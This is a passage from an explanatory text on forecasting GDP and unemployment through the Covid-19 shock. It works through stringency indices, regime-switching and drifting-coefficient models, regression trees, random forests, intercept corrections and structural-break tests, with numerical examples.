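Forecasters can also measure the new shock by how strict the restrictions were, usually with a stringency index that scores closures and other rules from 0 to 100. *Shock Covariates and Continuous Memory* (Campuzano Almeida, 2026) adds this index to a model of Ecuador's year-on-year quarterly GDP growth.

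The index has to enter as a change. If restrictions lower the level of output in proportion to the index S, then growth over four quarters depends on how much S has changed over those quarters:

y(t) = normal growth + β·(S(t) − S(t−4))/100

Campuzano Almeida estimated β at −19.04. The index was 87 points higher in the second quarter of 2020 than a year earlier, which implies a loss of 16.6 percentage points of growth. GDP actually fell by 18.0 percent. The next line of the table is that quarter, and the others show what the equation would imply a year later:

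| | Index | A year earlier | Effect on annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2020 | 87 | 0 | −16.6 points |
| Restrictions unchanged | 87 | 87 | 0 |
| Eased to 50 | 50 | 87 | +7.0 points |
| All lifted | 0 | 87 | +16.6 points |

With the index at 50, output is still well below normal, but growth is high because it is measured against an even worse quarter, which is known as a base effect. A forecaster who used the level of the index with the same coefficient would predict a loss of 9.5 points instead of a gain of 7.0. Ecuador's GDP grew by 19.3 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2021. Death counts in levels fail for the same reason, since Ecuador's peaked in a quarter when annual growth was above 10 percent.

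Adding the index reduced the model's typical one-quarter error within the sample from 2.48 to 1.83 percentage points. It helped much less outside the sample. When Campuzano Almeida estimated the model on data up to the third quarter of 2020, which included only three quarters of restrictions, the index and oil prices together reduced the error from 3.25 to 3.15 points. Re-estimating the model every quarter gave reductions of 11 to 15 percent, but those forecasts used the actual future values of the index and oil prices.

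Nobody had those values in 2020. A real-time forecast needs a forecast of government policy, and any error in that carries over to the growth forecast. With this coefficient, expecting the index to fall by 40 points over a year when it falls by only 20 makes the growth forecast 3.8 points too high. Policy was also hard to predict because it depended on infections. A forecaster could publish separate forecasts for different policy paths, much as Primiceri and Tambalotti did for the epidemic.

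Campuzano Almeida sets the index to zero from 2023, so by 2024 it affected the forecasts only by keeping the extreme quarters from distorting the other coefficients. In that respect it works like a set of dummy variables whose relative sizes come from data on restrictions.

### Legal orders and voluntary avoidance

In a regression of output on a stringency index alone, the coefficient combines the effect of the rules with the effect of voluntary caution. Governments imposed restrictions when infections were rising, which is also when frightened people stay at home.

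Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used mobile-phone records of customer visits to separate the effect of restrictions from that of voluntary caution. They compared similar US businesses within the same commuting zone but on opposite sides of a county or state line, with different rules on each side. People on both sides could see much the same local outbreak, so a difference in visits should mostly reflect the rules.

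The published version of *Fear, lockdown, and diversion* covers more than 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explain only 7 of those points, or about 12 percent of the fall. Visits began to fall before the orders and fell further in counties with more Covid deaths. Customers also moved from large, busy shops to quieter ones in the same industry, which a general closure order would not easily explain. NBER's *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business* reports a similar result whether neighbouring counties closed at different times or only one of them closed.

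Lifting the orders had a similarly modest effect. Chicago Booth reports that activity fell by an estimated 8 percent when governments imposed the orders and rose by an estimated 5 percent when they repealed them, a difference that is not statistically significant. In an update for the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, the effect of orders was 8.9 percent in a later period, compared with 7.7 percent in the spring.

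The comparison across borders could be wrong in either direction. If an order in one county also alarmed people in the next, visits would fall on both sides and the comparison would understate the order's effect. If shoppers crossed the border to an open shop, it would overstate the effect. Still, the error would have to be very large for legal orders to be the main cause of the fall in visits. The orders also changed where people spent money, moving customers from restaurants and bars to food shops and from "nonessential" to "essential" businesses. Customer visits are a poor measure of activity in manufacturing.

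Forecasters face the greatest risk at reopening. For Ecuador, the equation predicts that lifting all the restrictions adds 16.6 points to growth. If only 12 percent of the effect came from the rules, as with US customer visits, lifting them while people were still afraid would add about 2 points. The rest would come when the fear faded, regardless of the index's level at that time. A model with deaths as a predictor captures more of that fear, but its coefficient has to fall over time, as Stock and Watson's estimates did.

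## Letting regimes and coefficients change over time

Long before the pandemic, economists had ways to let a model's coefficients change. A model can switch between a few sets of parameters, let its coefficients drift a little each month, or estimate from the data how relationships differ from one situation to another.

### Switching between expansion and recession

In a Markov-switching model, the economy is always in one of a few regimes, and the chance of moving to another depends only on the current one. In the simplest version, GDP growth has one mean in expansions and a lower one in recessions. Forecasters can't observe the regime directly, so they infer it from growth.

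Hamilton, in *The Econbrowser Recession Indicator Index*, puts the chance that an expansion continues into the next quarter at 95 percent and the chance that a recession continues at 75 percent. These figures give the transition matrix:

| | Expansion next quarter | Recession next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion now | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Recession now | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Suppose quarterly growth averages 0.8 percent in expansions and −0.5 percent in recessions, with a standard deviation of 0.7 in both. Let P be the probability that the economy was in recession last quarter. A filter updates it in two steps:

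1. Before the new figure arrives, the probability of recession is r = 0.75·P + 0.05·(1 − P).
2. Once growth y is known, the new P is r·f_R(y) / [r·f_R(y) + (1 − r)·f_E(y)], where f_R and f_E are the probability densities of y in a recession and in an expansion.

A mild recession takes several quarters to recognise. If P starts at zero and growth is −0.5 percent for three quarters in a row, P rises to 23, then 60, then 83 percent. A fall of 9 percent, close to the US figure for the second quarter of 2020, raises P to practically 1. Such a fall is very improbable in either regime, but its density is about 35 billion times higher in a recession.

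The forecasts are still poor. With P near zero, the model predicts growth of about 0.7 percent for the quarter of the collapse. Even a forecaster who knew that a recession had begun would have predicted −0.5 percent and missed by 8.5 points, or 12 standard deviations. The forecast for the following quarter is 0.75 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × 0.8, or about −0.2 percent. If GDP then rebounds by 7 percent, that forecast misses by about 7 points, and the model then assigns as high a probability to an expansion as it had to a recession.

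Hamilton's index dated the turning points of the 2020 recession quickly. The index uses one additional quarter of GDP data to assess each quarter, and signals a recession if the probability of one is above 67 percent and the end of a recession if it is below 33 percent. On 30 July 2020 it dated the start of the recession to the first quarter of 2020, and on 28 January 2021 it dated the end to the second quarter of 2020. The recession that began in late 2007 was milder at first, and the index did not signal it until January 2009.

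### When the recession regime becomes a Covid regime

Re-estimating such a model on data that include 2020 can change what its regimes mean. Suppose a sample has 250 expansion quarters with average growth of 0.8 percent, 40 recession quarters with average growth of −0.5 percent, and one quarter with growth of −9 percent. A two-regime model can group the −9 percent quarter with the ordinary recessions, or it can put that quarter in one regime and all the other quarters in the second.

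Putting the −9 with the recessions adds about 70 to the sum of squared errors. Merging recessions with expansions adds only 58. The second grouping fits better, so the recession regime turns into a Covid regime and the model can no longer recognise an ordinary recession. (A full estimate would also take account of how long each regime lasts.)

*Bayesian Markov-Switching Partial Reduced-Rank Regression* (2025) fits two regimes to quarterly US data, partly to look for recessions and expansions. It finds one main switch, at the pandemic. One group of series depends on a single combination of predictors in the first regime and on three in the second. That could be a real change in economic relationships, but the second regime resembles the crisis period, so the extreme quarters may explain the difference. *Regime-Switching Models for Disaggregated Data* (2026), which covers 94 US series, first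 leaves out the Covid period so that it does not dominate the estimates, then extends the sample to the end of 2024.

Hamilton considered adding a third regime for severe collapses after finding that the second quarter of 2020 badly distorted the estimates. The new regime would have contained only that quarter, and he kept the old parameters fixed instead. A regime with one observation is also little use for forecasting, because one collapse in 291 quarters is statistically compatible with a true frequency anywhere from once every 13 years to once every 2,900 years.

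*Tracking the economy at high frequency* (2025) keeps two regimes but lets each recession and each expansion have its own depth and duration. The Covid recession can then be extremely deep without changing the estimated depth of earlier ones.

Eo and Morley (2023), in *Does the Survey of Professional Forecasters Help Predict the Shape of Recessions*, model US GDP from 1947 to 2022 with three regimes: expansions, L-shaped recessions that lower output permanently, and U-shaped recessions that end in a full recovery. The third regime separates recessions by shape rather than severity. To handle 2020, they apply Lenza and Primiceri's volatility scale to the recession means as well as the shocks. The estimated scale is 5.17 in the second quarter of 2020, and the part above 1 shrinks by 17 percent a quarter. A U-shaped recession normally lowers growth by 1.89 points a quarter, so the scaled version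 accounts for a fall of nearly 10 points. The model's other estimates stay close to their earlier values. However, the scale is estimated from the collapse itself, so it could not have been used to predict the collapse.

The model classifies the Covid recession as U-shaped, which supports the view that the loss of US output was temporary. But it allows only a full recovery or none, so it cannot detect a partial loss. Eo and Morley also tested it on the data available at the trough of each of the last four recessions, extended with professional forecasters' predictions. In each case, it identified the same shape as it does with hindsight. Four recessions are a small sample, though, and other economists dispute the classification of 2007–09 as U-shaped.

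### Coefficients that drift

In a time-varying parameter model, coefficients can take any value and usually change gradually. Each one follows a random walk:

y(t) = β(t)·x(t) + ε(t)

β(t) = β(t−1) + u(t)

Here x is the predictor and u is a random change that averages zero. If u has no variance, this is an ordinary regression.

Each month, the estimate of β moves part of the way towards y/x, the value that would have fit that month exactly. The share of the distance it covers is

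V·x² / (V·x² + σ²)

where V is the variance of the uncertainty about β before the new figure arrives, and σ is the standard deviation of the shock ε. Suppose the slope is 0.5, V is 0.01, σ is 1 and u has a standard deviation of 0.01. In an ordinary month with x = 1, the estimate covers about 1 percent of the distance.

With the extreme pair from earlier, −60 followed by +20, the slope moves 97 percent of the way to 20/(−60) and ends up at −0.31, so the model treats one strange month as a change in how the economy works. It also treats that month as extremely informative, so later data have little effect on the estimate. If the true slope is still 0.5 and all later months are ordinary, the estimate takes more than ten years to get halfway back.

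Allowing volatility to jump as well prevents this. Setting σ to 70 for that month, the scale Lenza and Primiceri estimated for April 2020, reduces the share to 0.7 percent and leaves the slope almost unchanged at 0.49. With σ at 20, the slope falls to 0.43.

Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011), in *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series*, describe a model with a separate switch for each kind of change:

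β(t) = β(t−1) + k1(t)·u(t)

log σ(t) = log σ(t−1) + k2(t)·v(t)

Each switch, k1 or k2, equals 1 when its parameter changes and 0 otherwise, and v is a random change in log volatility. A huge error can therefore raise σ without changing β. The higher volatility then lasts until another jump reverses it, unless the model also has outlier states like those of Carriero and colleagues. One extreme month is not enough to tell whether β or σ changed.

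*Exploring Monetary Policy Shocks with Large-Scale Bayesian VARs* lets some responses drift over time and uses shrinkage to limit the drift. Fat-tailed errors and stochastic volatility absorb the outliers. In monthly US data from 1995 to 2024, interest rate shocks had a stronger effect on goods prices after the pandemic. This is some evidence that a relationship changed, but the change need not be permanent, since the paper suggests it probably came from the unwinding of pandemic imbalances between supply and demand.

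### Regression trees in a VAR

Huber, Koop and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs*, doubted that models with breaks or drifting coefficients would work in 2020, because a break model would have too few observations after the break and smoothly drifting coefficients could not follow such sudden jumps. They replaced the linear equations of a VAR with regression trees, which learn the shape of the relationship from the data. A regression tree sorts the months into groups by yes-or-no conditions on the predictors, then predicts the same value for every month in a group.

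In a tree for German GDP estimated on data up to 2019, the first condition was whether GDP growth in the previous month was below −1.392. With data up to June 2020, the tree gained a new first condition, whether industrial production growth was below −16.96, and the rest of the tree did not change. Six months met the new condition, and Huber and colleagues identify them as the pandemic months. This works much like adding dummy variables, except that an algorithm selects the months.

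Their full model adds up 250 small trees for each of six series. They used it to nowcast quarterly GDP growth in Germany, France, Italy and Spain from 2011 to mid-2020, with the data available at the time, and compared it with a linear VAR. They made a nowcast in each month of the quarter, which gives 12 comparisons:

| Nowcasts for | Trees had the lower RMSFE | Trees had the better density score |
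|---|---|---|
| 2011–2019 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| 2011 to mid-2020 | 4 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Adding two quarters to the evaluation period reversed the result for point forecasts. For German nowcasts made in the third month of the quarter, the root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE) over the longer period was 1.61 percentage points with trees and 1.00 with the linear VAR.

The trees had better density scores because their forecast distributions widened quickly. A group with only a few months gives a very uncertain prediction, and the prior on the predictions also becomes looser as the range of the data grows. The distributions were still much too narrow. If they had been right, the forecast errors, rescaled by the forecast distribution, would have had a variance of 1, but for the third-month nowcasts in Spain it was about 20 with trees and 36 with the linear VAR.

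Huber and colleagues also added Covid cases and Google mobility data to the trees. This improved the density scores for March and April 2020 in all four countries. The scores improved even in January, when there were hardly any cases, because the extra variables widened the forecast distribution. So at least some of the improvement came from greater uncertainty and not from information about the epidemic.

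### Machine learning outside the range of past data

An ordinary tree predicts the average outcome of a group of past months, so it can never predict anything worse than the worst month in its data. If the months in a group had growth of −1, −2 and −3 percent, the prediction is −2 percent, however bad the latest figures are. A random forest has the same limit because it averages the predictions of many trees.

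A macroeconomic random forest fits a small linear equation in each group instead of taking an average. If that equation is y = 0.5·x and x is −60, the prediction is −30, even if y has never been below −3. The forest works like an autoregression whose coefficients depend on economic conditions.

*Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* (Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović, 2021) compared about 20 models, including both kinds of forest, neural networks and penalised linear regressions. The models used 112 monthly UK series and 19 US ones to forecast 12 UK indicators one to three months ahead, from January 2008 to autumn 2020, and were re-estimated each month.

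For total hours worked, which swung further than ever before, only the four macroeconomic random forests beat a simple autoregression one month ahead. Their mean squared errors were 22 to 31 percent lower than the autoregression's, while those of the other nonlinear models were 5 to 50 percent higher. But three months ahead, over the whole period from 2008, the same four forests had mean squared errors 1.4 to 4.6 times the autoregression's.

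Flexible models can fit a relationship that does not hold in the next recession, as happened with the housing component of the retail price index. The data began in 1998, so they covered only one earlier recession, that of 2008–09, when house prices and economic activity collapsed together. In 2020 most of the models predicted another collapse in housing prices, which did not happen. Linear models with many predictors had mean squared errors more than ten times the autoregression's. Only the two macroeconomic random forests whose linear equations used only the index's own past values beat the autoregression. Similarly, linear models predicted a collapse in employment that the government's support for jobs prevented.

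Goulet Coulombe and colleagues advise caution because, with about 20 models, 12 indicators and less than a year of pandemic data, some models will do well by luck. Galvao concluded from this and related work that forecasting models needed to be adaptable in 2020, but that too much adaptability can make forecasts worse.

### Why these models expect changes of past size

Suppose a break model has found four past regimes with average quarterly growth of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5 percent. To forecast beyond a possible new break, it needs an assumption about the next regime. Bauwens and colleagues describe two common assumptions, which are that the new coefficients come from a distribution that reflects all past regimes, or that they come from one centred on the latest regime. In both cases the model estimates the width of the distribution from past changes.

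The four means average 0.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the model predicts that the next regime will have a mean of roughly 0.3 to 1.1. A mean of −9 would be more than 50 standard deviations below the average. If the economist treats 2020 as a fifth regime with that mean, the average falls to −1.2 and the standard deviation rises to 4.3, so the model goes from predicting too little change to predicting far too much.

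Assuming no link between regimes, as Adams and MacKay do, doesn't solve this. Bauwens and colleagues warn that the assumption could make forecasts right after a break extreme and unreasonable.

The same limit applies to drifting coefficients, because the model estimates the variance of u from past drift. It also applies to regression trees, where Huber and colleagues' prior gives about a 95 percent probability that the model's central prediction lies between the lowest and highest values in the data. Macroeconomic random forests can predict values outside that range, but only by extending relationships estimated from past data.

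### Forecasting gains before 2020

Even in calmer times, modelling breaks improved forecasts only slightly. Bauwens and colleagues compared eight models with breaks or drifting coefficients against simpler alternatives, such as autoregressions estimated on all past data or only on a recent window. They used 39 quarterly and 21 monthly US series from 1959 to 2011 and forecast roughly the last 60 percent of each.

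In forecasts one quarter ahead, a break model had the lowest RMSFE for 85 percent of the quarterly series. If all the models had been equally good, a break model would have come first only about half the time. For the monthly series, a break model came first in 67 percent of cases. But the best break model usually beat the best simple one by less than 5 percent, and the average gain was not statistically significant. No single break model was best throughout, so a forecaster could not have known in advance which one to use.

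The simple models gave the best density forecasts for about 80 percent of the quarterly series and 95 percent of the monthly ones. Autoregressions estimated on a recent window did especially well. The average difference was again not statistically significant.

About three quarters of the series had at least one break. In the examples Bauwens and colleagues examined, the error variance changed most between regimes, the constant changed in some series, and the slope was usually more stable.

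## Adjusting forecasts after a break without modelling it

If a break mainly shifts the mean of a series, a forecaster can often improve the forecasts without estimating the new mean or finding the change-point. Some methods adjust the forecast using recent errors, and others estimate the model mostly on recent data. Both lose some precision in stable periods but recover faster after a break. Both rely on the latest observations to predict the future, which was risky in spring 2020.

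### Adding the last error to the next forecast

After a location shift, a model's forecasts have the same average error every period, so the simplest remedy is to add the last forecast error to the next forecast. Economists call this an intercept correction because it works like a change in the equation's constant. *Volatility Forecasting Using Similarity-based Parameter Correction and Aggregated Shock Information* (2024) distinguishes automated corrections, which use past errors, from discretionary ones, which forecasters make for events they expect.

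In the autoregression with mean μ and slope φ, the forecast from origin T is μ + φ·(y(T) − μ), and the last error was y(T) − μ − φ·(y(T−1) − μ). When we add the two, μ cancels:

y(T) + φ·(y(T) − y(T−1))

The differenced device is a robust forecasting device that starts from the latest value and assumes that a share φ of the latest change will happen again. Its formula has no long-run mean, so the forecast is not pulled back towards an outdated one. Andrew Martinez, in his section of *Forecasting* (2020), credits the idea of differencing to a 2006 paper by Hendry. He points out that many models, including VARs and dynamic factor models, contain a long-run mean and so share the weakness that the device removes.

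To find the device's error, suppose the mean has moved to μ* and the last two observations both come from the new regime:

y(T+1) = μ* + φ·(y(T) − μ*) + ε(T+1)

y(T) = μ* + φ·(y(T−1) − μ*) + ε(T)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

y(T+1) − y(T) = φ·(y(T) − y(T−1)) + ε(T+1) − ε(T)

The device predicts the first term on the right, so its error is ε(T+1) − ε(T). The error averages zero whatever the new mean is, but it contains two independent shocks, so its variance is 2σ², twice the error variance of a model with the correct mean.

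In the earlier example, φ was 0.5 and the mean fell from 0 to −8. Without random shocks, the device's first forecast after the break is 4 too high, as is the original model's. The device then forecasts the next three values (−6, −7 and −7.5) exactly, while the original model's forecasts stay 4 too high.

The original model's average squared error is σ² plus the squared product of (1 − φ) and the shift, so the device is more accurate, despite its extra noise, only when the shift exceeds σ/(1 − φ). This threshold is two standard deviations of the shocks when φ = 0.5 and 50 standard deviations when φ = 0.98, as in the unemployment example. It is the same at longer horizons because the original model's bias and the device's extra noise grow by the same factor.

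A forecaster can reduce the noise by adding the average of the last few errors to the forecast. Averaging four errors lowers the variance from 2σ² to 1.25σ², but the correction takes four periods to reach full size. *postshock* (2026) cites work by Chevillon showing that the best strategy also depends on the horizon, the sample size and how recently the shift happened.

### The same correction after an outlier

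Suppose a series with φ = 0.5 has been at its mean of 0, and the latest figure is −10. The original model forecasts −5 for the next period. The device forecasts −10 + 0.5 × (−10) = −15. Which is better depends on what caused the drop:

| Cause of the −10 | Next outcome | Original model (−5) | Device (−15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean fell by 20 | −15 | 10 too high | Correct |
| One large shock, fading at the usual pace | −5 | Correct | 10 too low |
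| A measurement error in one period | 0 | 5 too low | 15 too low |

The device does worst with the measurement error, where its forecast misses by three times as much as the original model's. It misses again a period later. The series is back at 0, but the device extrapolates the rise from −10 and forecasts +5, while the original model correctly forecasts 0.

The data up to the −10 are the same in all three rows, so the forecaster has to judge whether the change will last. A forecaster who uses the device assumes that it will.

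US unemployment in 2020 shows how that assumption could lead to large forecast errors. The official rate rose by 10.3 points in April, to 14.7 percent. With φ = 0.98, the device would have forecast 14.7 + 0.98 × 10.3, or about 24.8 percent, for May. The original model with a mean of 5 percent would have forecast 14.5 percent. The official May rate was 13.3 percent.

Forecasters can hedge by combining corrected and uncorrected forecasts. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) weights the two by their past losses, so a harmful correction loses influence. But this happens only after the correction has done some harm, and in the spring of 2020 a single month's error could be enormous.

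### UK unemployment in 2020

*The value of robust statistical forecasts in the Covid-19 pandemic*, by Castle, Doornik and Hendry, compares a structural model of monthly UK unemployment with a robust forecasting device called Cardt. The structural model, estimated on data from 2002 to 2019, predicts unemployment from its previous value, wages and a rough measure of profitability (output growth plus inflation, minus the long-term interest rate). It implies a long-run unemployment rate of about 5 percent, and it fitted the financial crisis without dummies for outliers or shifts.

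Cardt averages three simple forecasts, one with an intercept correction, then smooths the result with an autoregression. It relies mainly on recent changes in the series but dampens trends and discards very large changes, so it is less prone to extreme extrapolation than the plain differenced device.

In April 2020, UK output was 28 percent lower than a year earlier. The structural model's coefficient on profitability was −0.028, so this fall alone added about 0.8 percentage points to its unemployment forecast for that month. But unemployment hardly moved, with the government's furlough scheme paying 80 percent of the wages of workers whose employers kept them on.

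Castle and colleagues also tried a version of the structural model with a dummy variable for March to May, which they re-estimated as data arrived. One month of data was too little for a useful estimate, but two were enough to improve the forecasts substantially. These are the forecasts made in April for the number of unemployed people in April to June:

| | Millions unemployed |
|---|---|
| Structural model | 1.546 |
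| Structural model with lockdown dummy | 1.377 |
| Cardt | 1.321 |
| Actual | 1.338 |

Cardt did best in 2020 as a whole, though not in the calm year before it. The table shows average absolute errors in percentage points:

| | 2019, one month ahead | 2019, three months ahead | 2020, one month ahead | 2020, three months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural model | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
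| Cardt | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Average of the two forecasts | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.45 |

The 2020 figures cover only the months to September, and Cardt's advantage came from the lockdown. Cardt missed the rise in unemployment that began in the summer. Its three-month forecasts for August and September were off by about 0.8 points, compared with 0.2 and 0.3 for the structural model.

The structural model did badly in April even though Castle and colleagues gave it the actual profitability figures for the months it was forecasting, which nobody had in real time. When they replaced those figures with Cardt's forecasts of profitability, the one-month error for April fell from 0.82 to 0.25 points. Cardt's forecasts missed the collapse in output, and by chance this offset the model's failure to allow for furlough. In May and June, the version using Cardt's forecasts did worse than the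 one using the actual figures.

Castle and colleagues read the structural forecast as an estimate of what unemployment would have been without the government's support. On that reading, furlough and related policies kept about 169,000 people out of unemployment, the difference between 1.546 and 1.377 million. Using the difference between the structural model's forecast and Cardt's instead gives 225,000.

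This reading requires strong assumptions. The relationship estimated before 2020 has to hold for a fall in output far larger than any in the estimation data. The gap must also have no other cause, yet the dummy absorbs all the model's errors in those months. Some of that error could come from people who lost their jobs but were counted as outside the labour force, as happened in the euro area. The model also takes actual output as given. If furlough pay supported spending, output would have fallen further without it, and the true effect would be larger than the estimate.

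When Castle and colleagues extended the estimation sample to September 2020, the coefficient on profitability shrank from −0.028 to −0.003. Their test placed the change in March, which fits the furlough scheme, but lockdown began in the same month, so the timing doesn't show whether the scheme caused the change. It seems safe to conclude that policy held unemployment down, but the figure of 169,000 is only a rough guide to how much. Castle and colleagues also concluded from the summer figures that furlough had delayed the rise in unemployment more than prevented it, though they had only a few months of data.

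### Borrowing the errors of 2008

An ordinary intercept correction uses a recent forecast error, but in April 2020 the useful errors had not happened yet. Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2020), in *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery*, instead used errors from the financial crisis. They ran 11 mixed-frequency models, which predict quarterly GDP growth from a monthly indicator, with each of six indicators. The forecasts used monthly data through March, the latest available at the end of April 2020.

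They then made forecasts with the same models as if it were the autumn of 2008, and recorded the errors for each quarter from the third quarter of 2008 to the third quarter of 2011. For a forecast h quarters ahead, the correction is

corrected forecast = 2020 forecast + (actual growth after 2008 − 2008 forecast)

This can be rearranged as actual growth after 2008 plus the difference between the model's two forecasts. The method therefore predicts a repeat of the financial crisis, adjusted for how much better or worse the model's outlook was in 2020.

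US GDP fell at an annual rate of 4.8 percent in the first quarter of 2020, according to the first official estimate. These are the average nowcasts for each indicator, also at annual rates:

| Monthly indicator | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | −1.3% | −0.5% |
| Employment | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Credit spread | −0.4% | −2.9% |
| Stock market volatility | −0.3% | −4.7% |
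| Purchasing managers' survey | 2.1% | −1.5% |
| Financial conditions index | 3.0% | −0.9% |

The correction improved five of the six nowcasts and reduced the average miss from 5.6 to 3.2 points. It worsened the nowcast from industrial production because several models using that indicator had produced estimates that were too low for the third quarter of 2008.

Foroni and colleagues also corrected outside forecasts made at the end of March 2020. Their correction changed the median second-quarter forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters from growth of 2.1 percent to a fall of 7.4 percent, and the New York Fed's from growth of 0.3 percent to a fall of 11.0 percent. Both corrected forecasts were still far too high, since GDP fell at an annual rate of roughly 31 percent.

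The correction made forecasts of the recovery worse. It changed the survey's forecast for the third quarter from growth of 2.0 percent to a fall of 4.1 percent, but output rebounded. In nearly all the uncorrected models that used industrial production, GDP returned to its pre-pandemic level during 2021, which was about right. In the corrected forecasts from industrial production and employment, GDP might not reach that level even by the end of 2022. The correction carried the slow recovery after 2008 over into the forecasts for 2021.

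In their November 2020 version, Foroni and colleagues concluded that this correction worked best of the methods they tried. For GDP, that conclusion rests mainly on one quarter. They were also somewhat reassured by how closely the corrected forecasts agreed. A single common component explained more than 94 percent of the variation in the corrected forecasts, compared with 65 percent in the uncorrected ones. Some of that agreement is automatic, because every corrected forecast contains the same actual growth figures from 2008 to 2011.

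The analogy worked less well in some other countries. Industrial production fell by 18 percent in France and 33 percent in Italy in March 2020, so the uncorrected models already predicted deep recessions. The correction changed the median French forecast for 2020 from a fall of 8.5 percent to one of 2.7 percent. By October, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected a fall of 9.8 percent. The Italian forecast also moved away from the IMF's.

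A correction based on more than one past episode depends less on a single analogy. *Volatility Forecasting Using Similarity-based Parameter Correction and Aggregated Shock Information* takes a weighted average over a pool of comparable events. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) applies errors from the 1970s to later inflation forecasts. It calls the choice of one reference window somewhat arbitrary and also tries an average over many forecast origins. In 2020, though, forecasters had no earlier post-war recession to draw on that had begun with a shutdown and ended with a reopening.

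### How much past data to use

A forecaster who suspects a recent break can also re-estimate the model using only data from after the break. This removes the bias from the old regime, but the smaller sample makes the estimates noisier.

Suppose we want to forecast a series without persistence from its average, using 120 months of data, and the mean shifted by δ after month 108. The shocks have a standard deviation of 1. The average of the last 12 months is unbiased and has a variance of 1/12, or 0.083. The average of all 120 months has a variance of only 1/120, or 0.008, but it is off by 0.9δ because nine tenths of the data come from the old regime. The two are equally accurate when

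(0.9δ)² + 0.008 = 0.083

which gives δ of about 0.3. For a smaller shift, it is better to ignore the break and keep all the data.

This comparison assumes that the forecaster knows the date of the break. Eklund and colleagues tested several methods that don't require the date. A rolling window, for instance, uses only the last 20 or 60 periods. Exponential weighting keeps all the data but gives older observations less weight. A third method makes a forecast from every possible window that ends with the latest observation, then averages the forecasts.

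They compared these with a monitoring strategy, in which the forecaster uses the full sample until a CUSUM monitor signals a break. The forecaster then waits five periods before gradually moving weight to a model estimated only on newer data.

In one set of simulations, monitoring started after 100 periods and the mean shifted around period 110. The table shows the RMSFE up to period 150, relative to a model that uses all the data and ignores the break:

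| Method | No shift | Mean rises by 0.4 | Mean rises by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, with a 20-period transition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Rolling window of 20 periods | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| Rolling window of 60 periods | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Average over all windows | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Exponential weights, fast decay | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.80 |
| Exponential weights, slow decay (5% a period) | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

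The short window does best after the large shift but loses 9 percent when nothing has changed. Averaging over windows gains less after the shift but loses almost nothing in the stable case, and the forecaster doesn't have to choose a window length. Monitoring is safe but gains very little, because the forecaster keeps using the old model until the alarm.

Eklund and colleagues found much the same in 94 quarterly UK series and 97 US ones, again relative to the full sample:

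| Forecast period | Monitoring | Average over all windows |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 1992–1999 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| UK, 2000–2008 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| US, 1975–1986 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| US, 1986–1997 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| US, 1998–2008 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

A Bai–Perron test found breaks in 33 of the UK series but only six of the US ones, which probably explains why the robust methods helped more in Britain. Monitoring did avoid very large errors. Its error was never more than 5 percent above the benchmark's for any UK series, whereas fast exponential weighting was almost 16 times worse than the benchmark for one US series. Eklund and colleagues still found monitoring hard to recommend because its average gain was so small.

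All these data end before the pandemic, and the simulations don't cover the problem that 2020 created. Giving more weight to recent data helps if they are ordinary observations from a new regime. The extreme pair of months that had 94 percent of the weight in the earlier 20-year sample would have 99 percent in a 40-month window. A forecaster who shortened the window in 2021 to adapt to a new economy would have estimated the coefficients almost entirely from the collapse and rebound. Averaging over windows wouldn't have solved this, because every window reaching back to spring 2020 included those months.

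Foroni and colleagues tried choosing data by its similarity to the pandemic period instead of its age, estimating their models only on 2002 to 2013. This had little effect on most of their forecasts. When they used only 2008 to 2011, the nowcast from industrial production was −4.2 percent, close to the actual −4.8, but the one from stock market volatility was too low at −7.6.

### Testing whether a break matters for forecasting

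A forecaster needs to know whether the coefficients changed enough to justify discarding the older data. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, built a test for this. An ordinary break test only checks whether the coefficients changed at all.

In the example with a shifting mean, let τ be the share of the T observations that come before the break. If the forecaster knows the date, post-break data give the better forecast when

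T·τ·(1 − τ)·(δ/σ)² > 1

This generalises the calculation with 120 months, where T·τ·(1 − τ) is 10.8 and the threshold for δ is again about 0.3σ. The left-hand side is the squared ratio of the shift to its standard error, so a break of known date is worth modelling if it is larger than the standard error of its estimated size.

The threshold is higher when the forecaster has to estimate the break date, because a wrong date either includes data from before the break or discards useful data from after it. Boot and Pick found by simulation that the break then has to reach about 1.2 standard errors if it comes 85 percent of the way through the sample, and 3 if it comes 15 percent of the way through.

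Their test uses a statistic much like the sup-Wald but compares it with higher critical values, because it tests for more than the existence of a break. At the 5 percent level, these values range from 11.4 for a late break to 23.7 for an early one, compared with just under 9 for the ordinary test. The statistic also weights each coefficient by the current value of its predictor, because even a large change in a coefficient has no effect on the next forecast if its predictor is zero.

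Boot and Pick applied their test to 130 monthly US series, making one-month forecasts from 1970 to 2015 with autoregressions estimated on the previous 120 months. With one lag, the sup-Wald test found a break in 22 percent of the samples and their test found one in 10 percent. With six lags, the figures were 11 and 4 percent. In the samples where at least one of the tests found a break, following their test lowered the average squared forecast error by 5.2 percent with one lag and 7.1 percent with six. These gains are relative to acting on every break the sup-Wald test finds, so they don't show how either approach compares with ignoring breaks.

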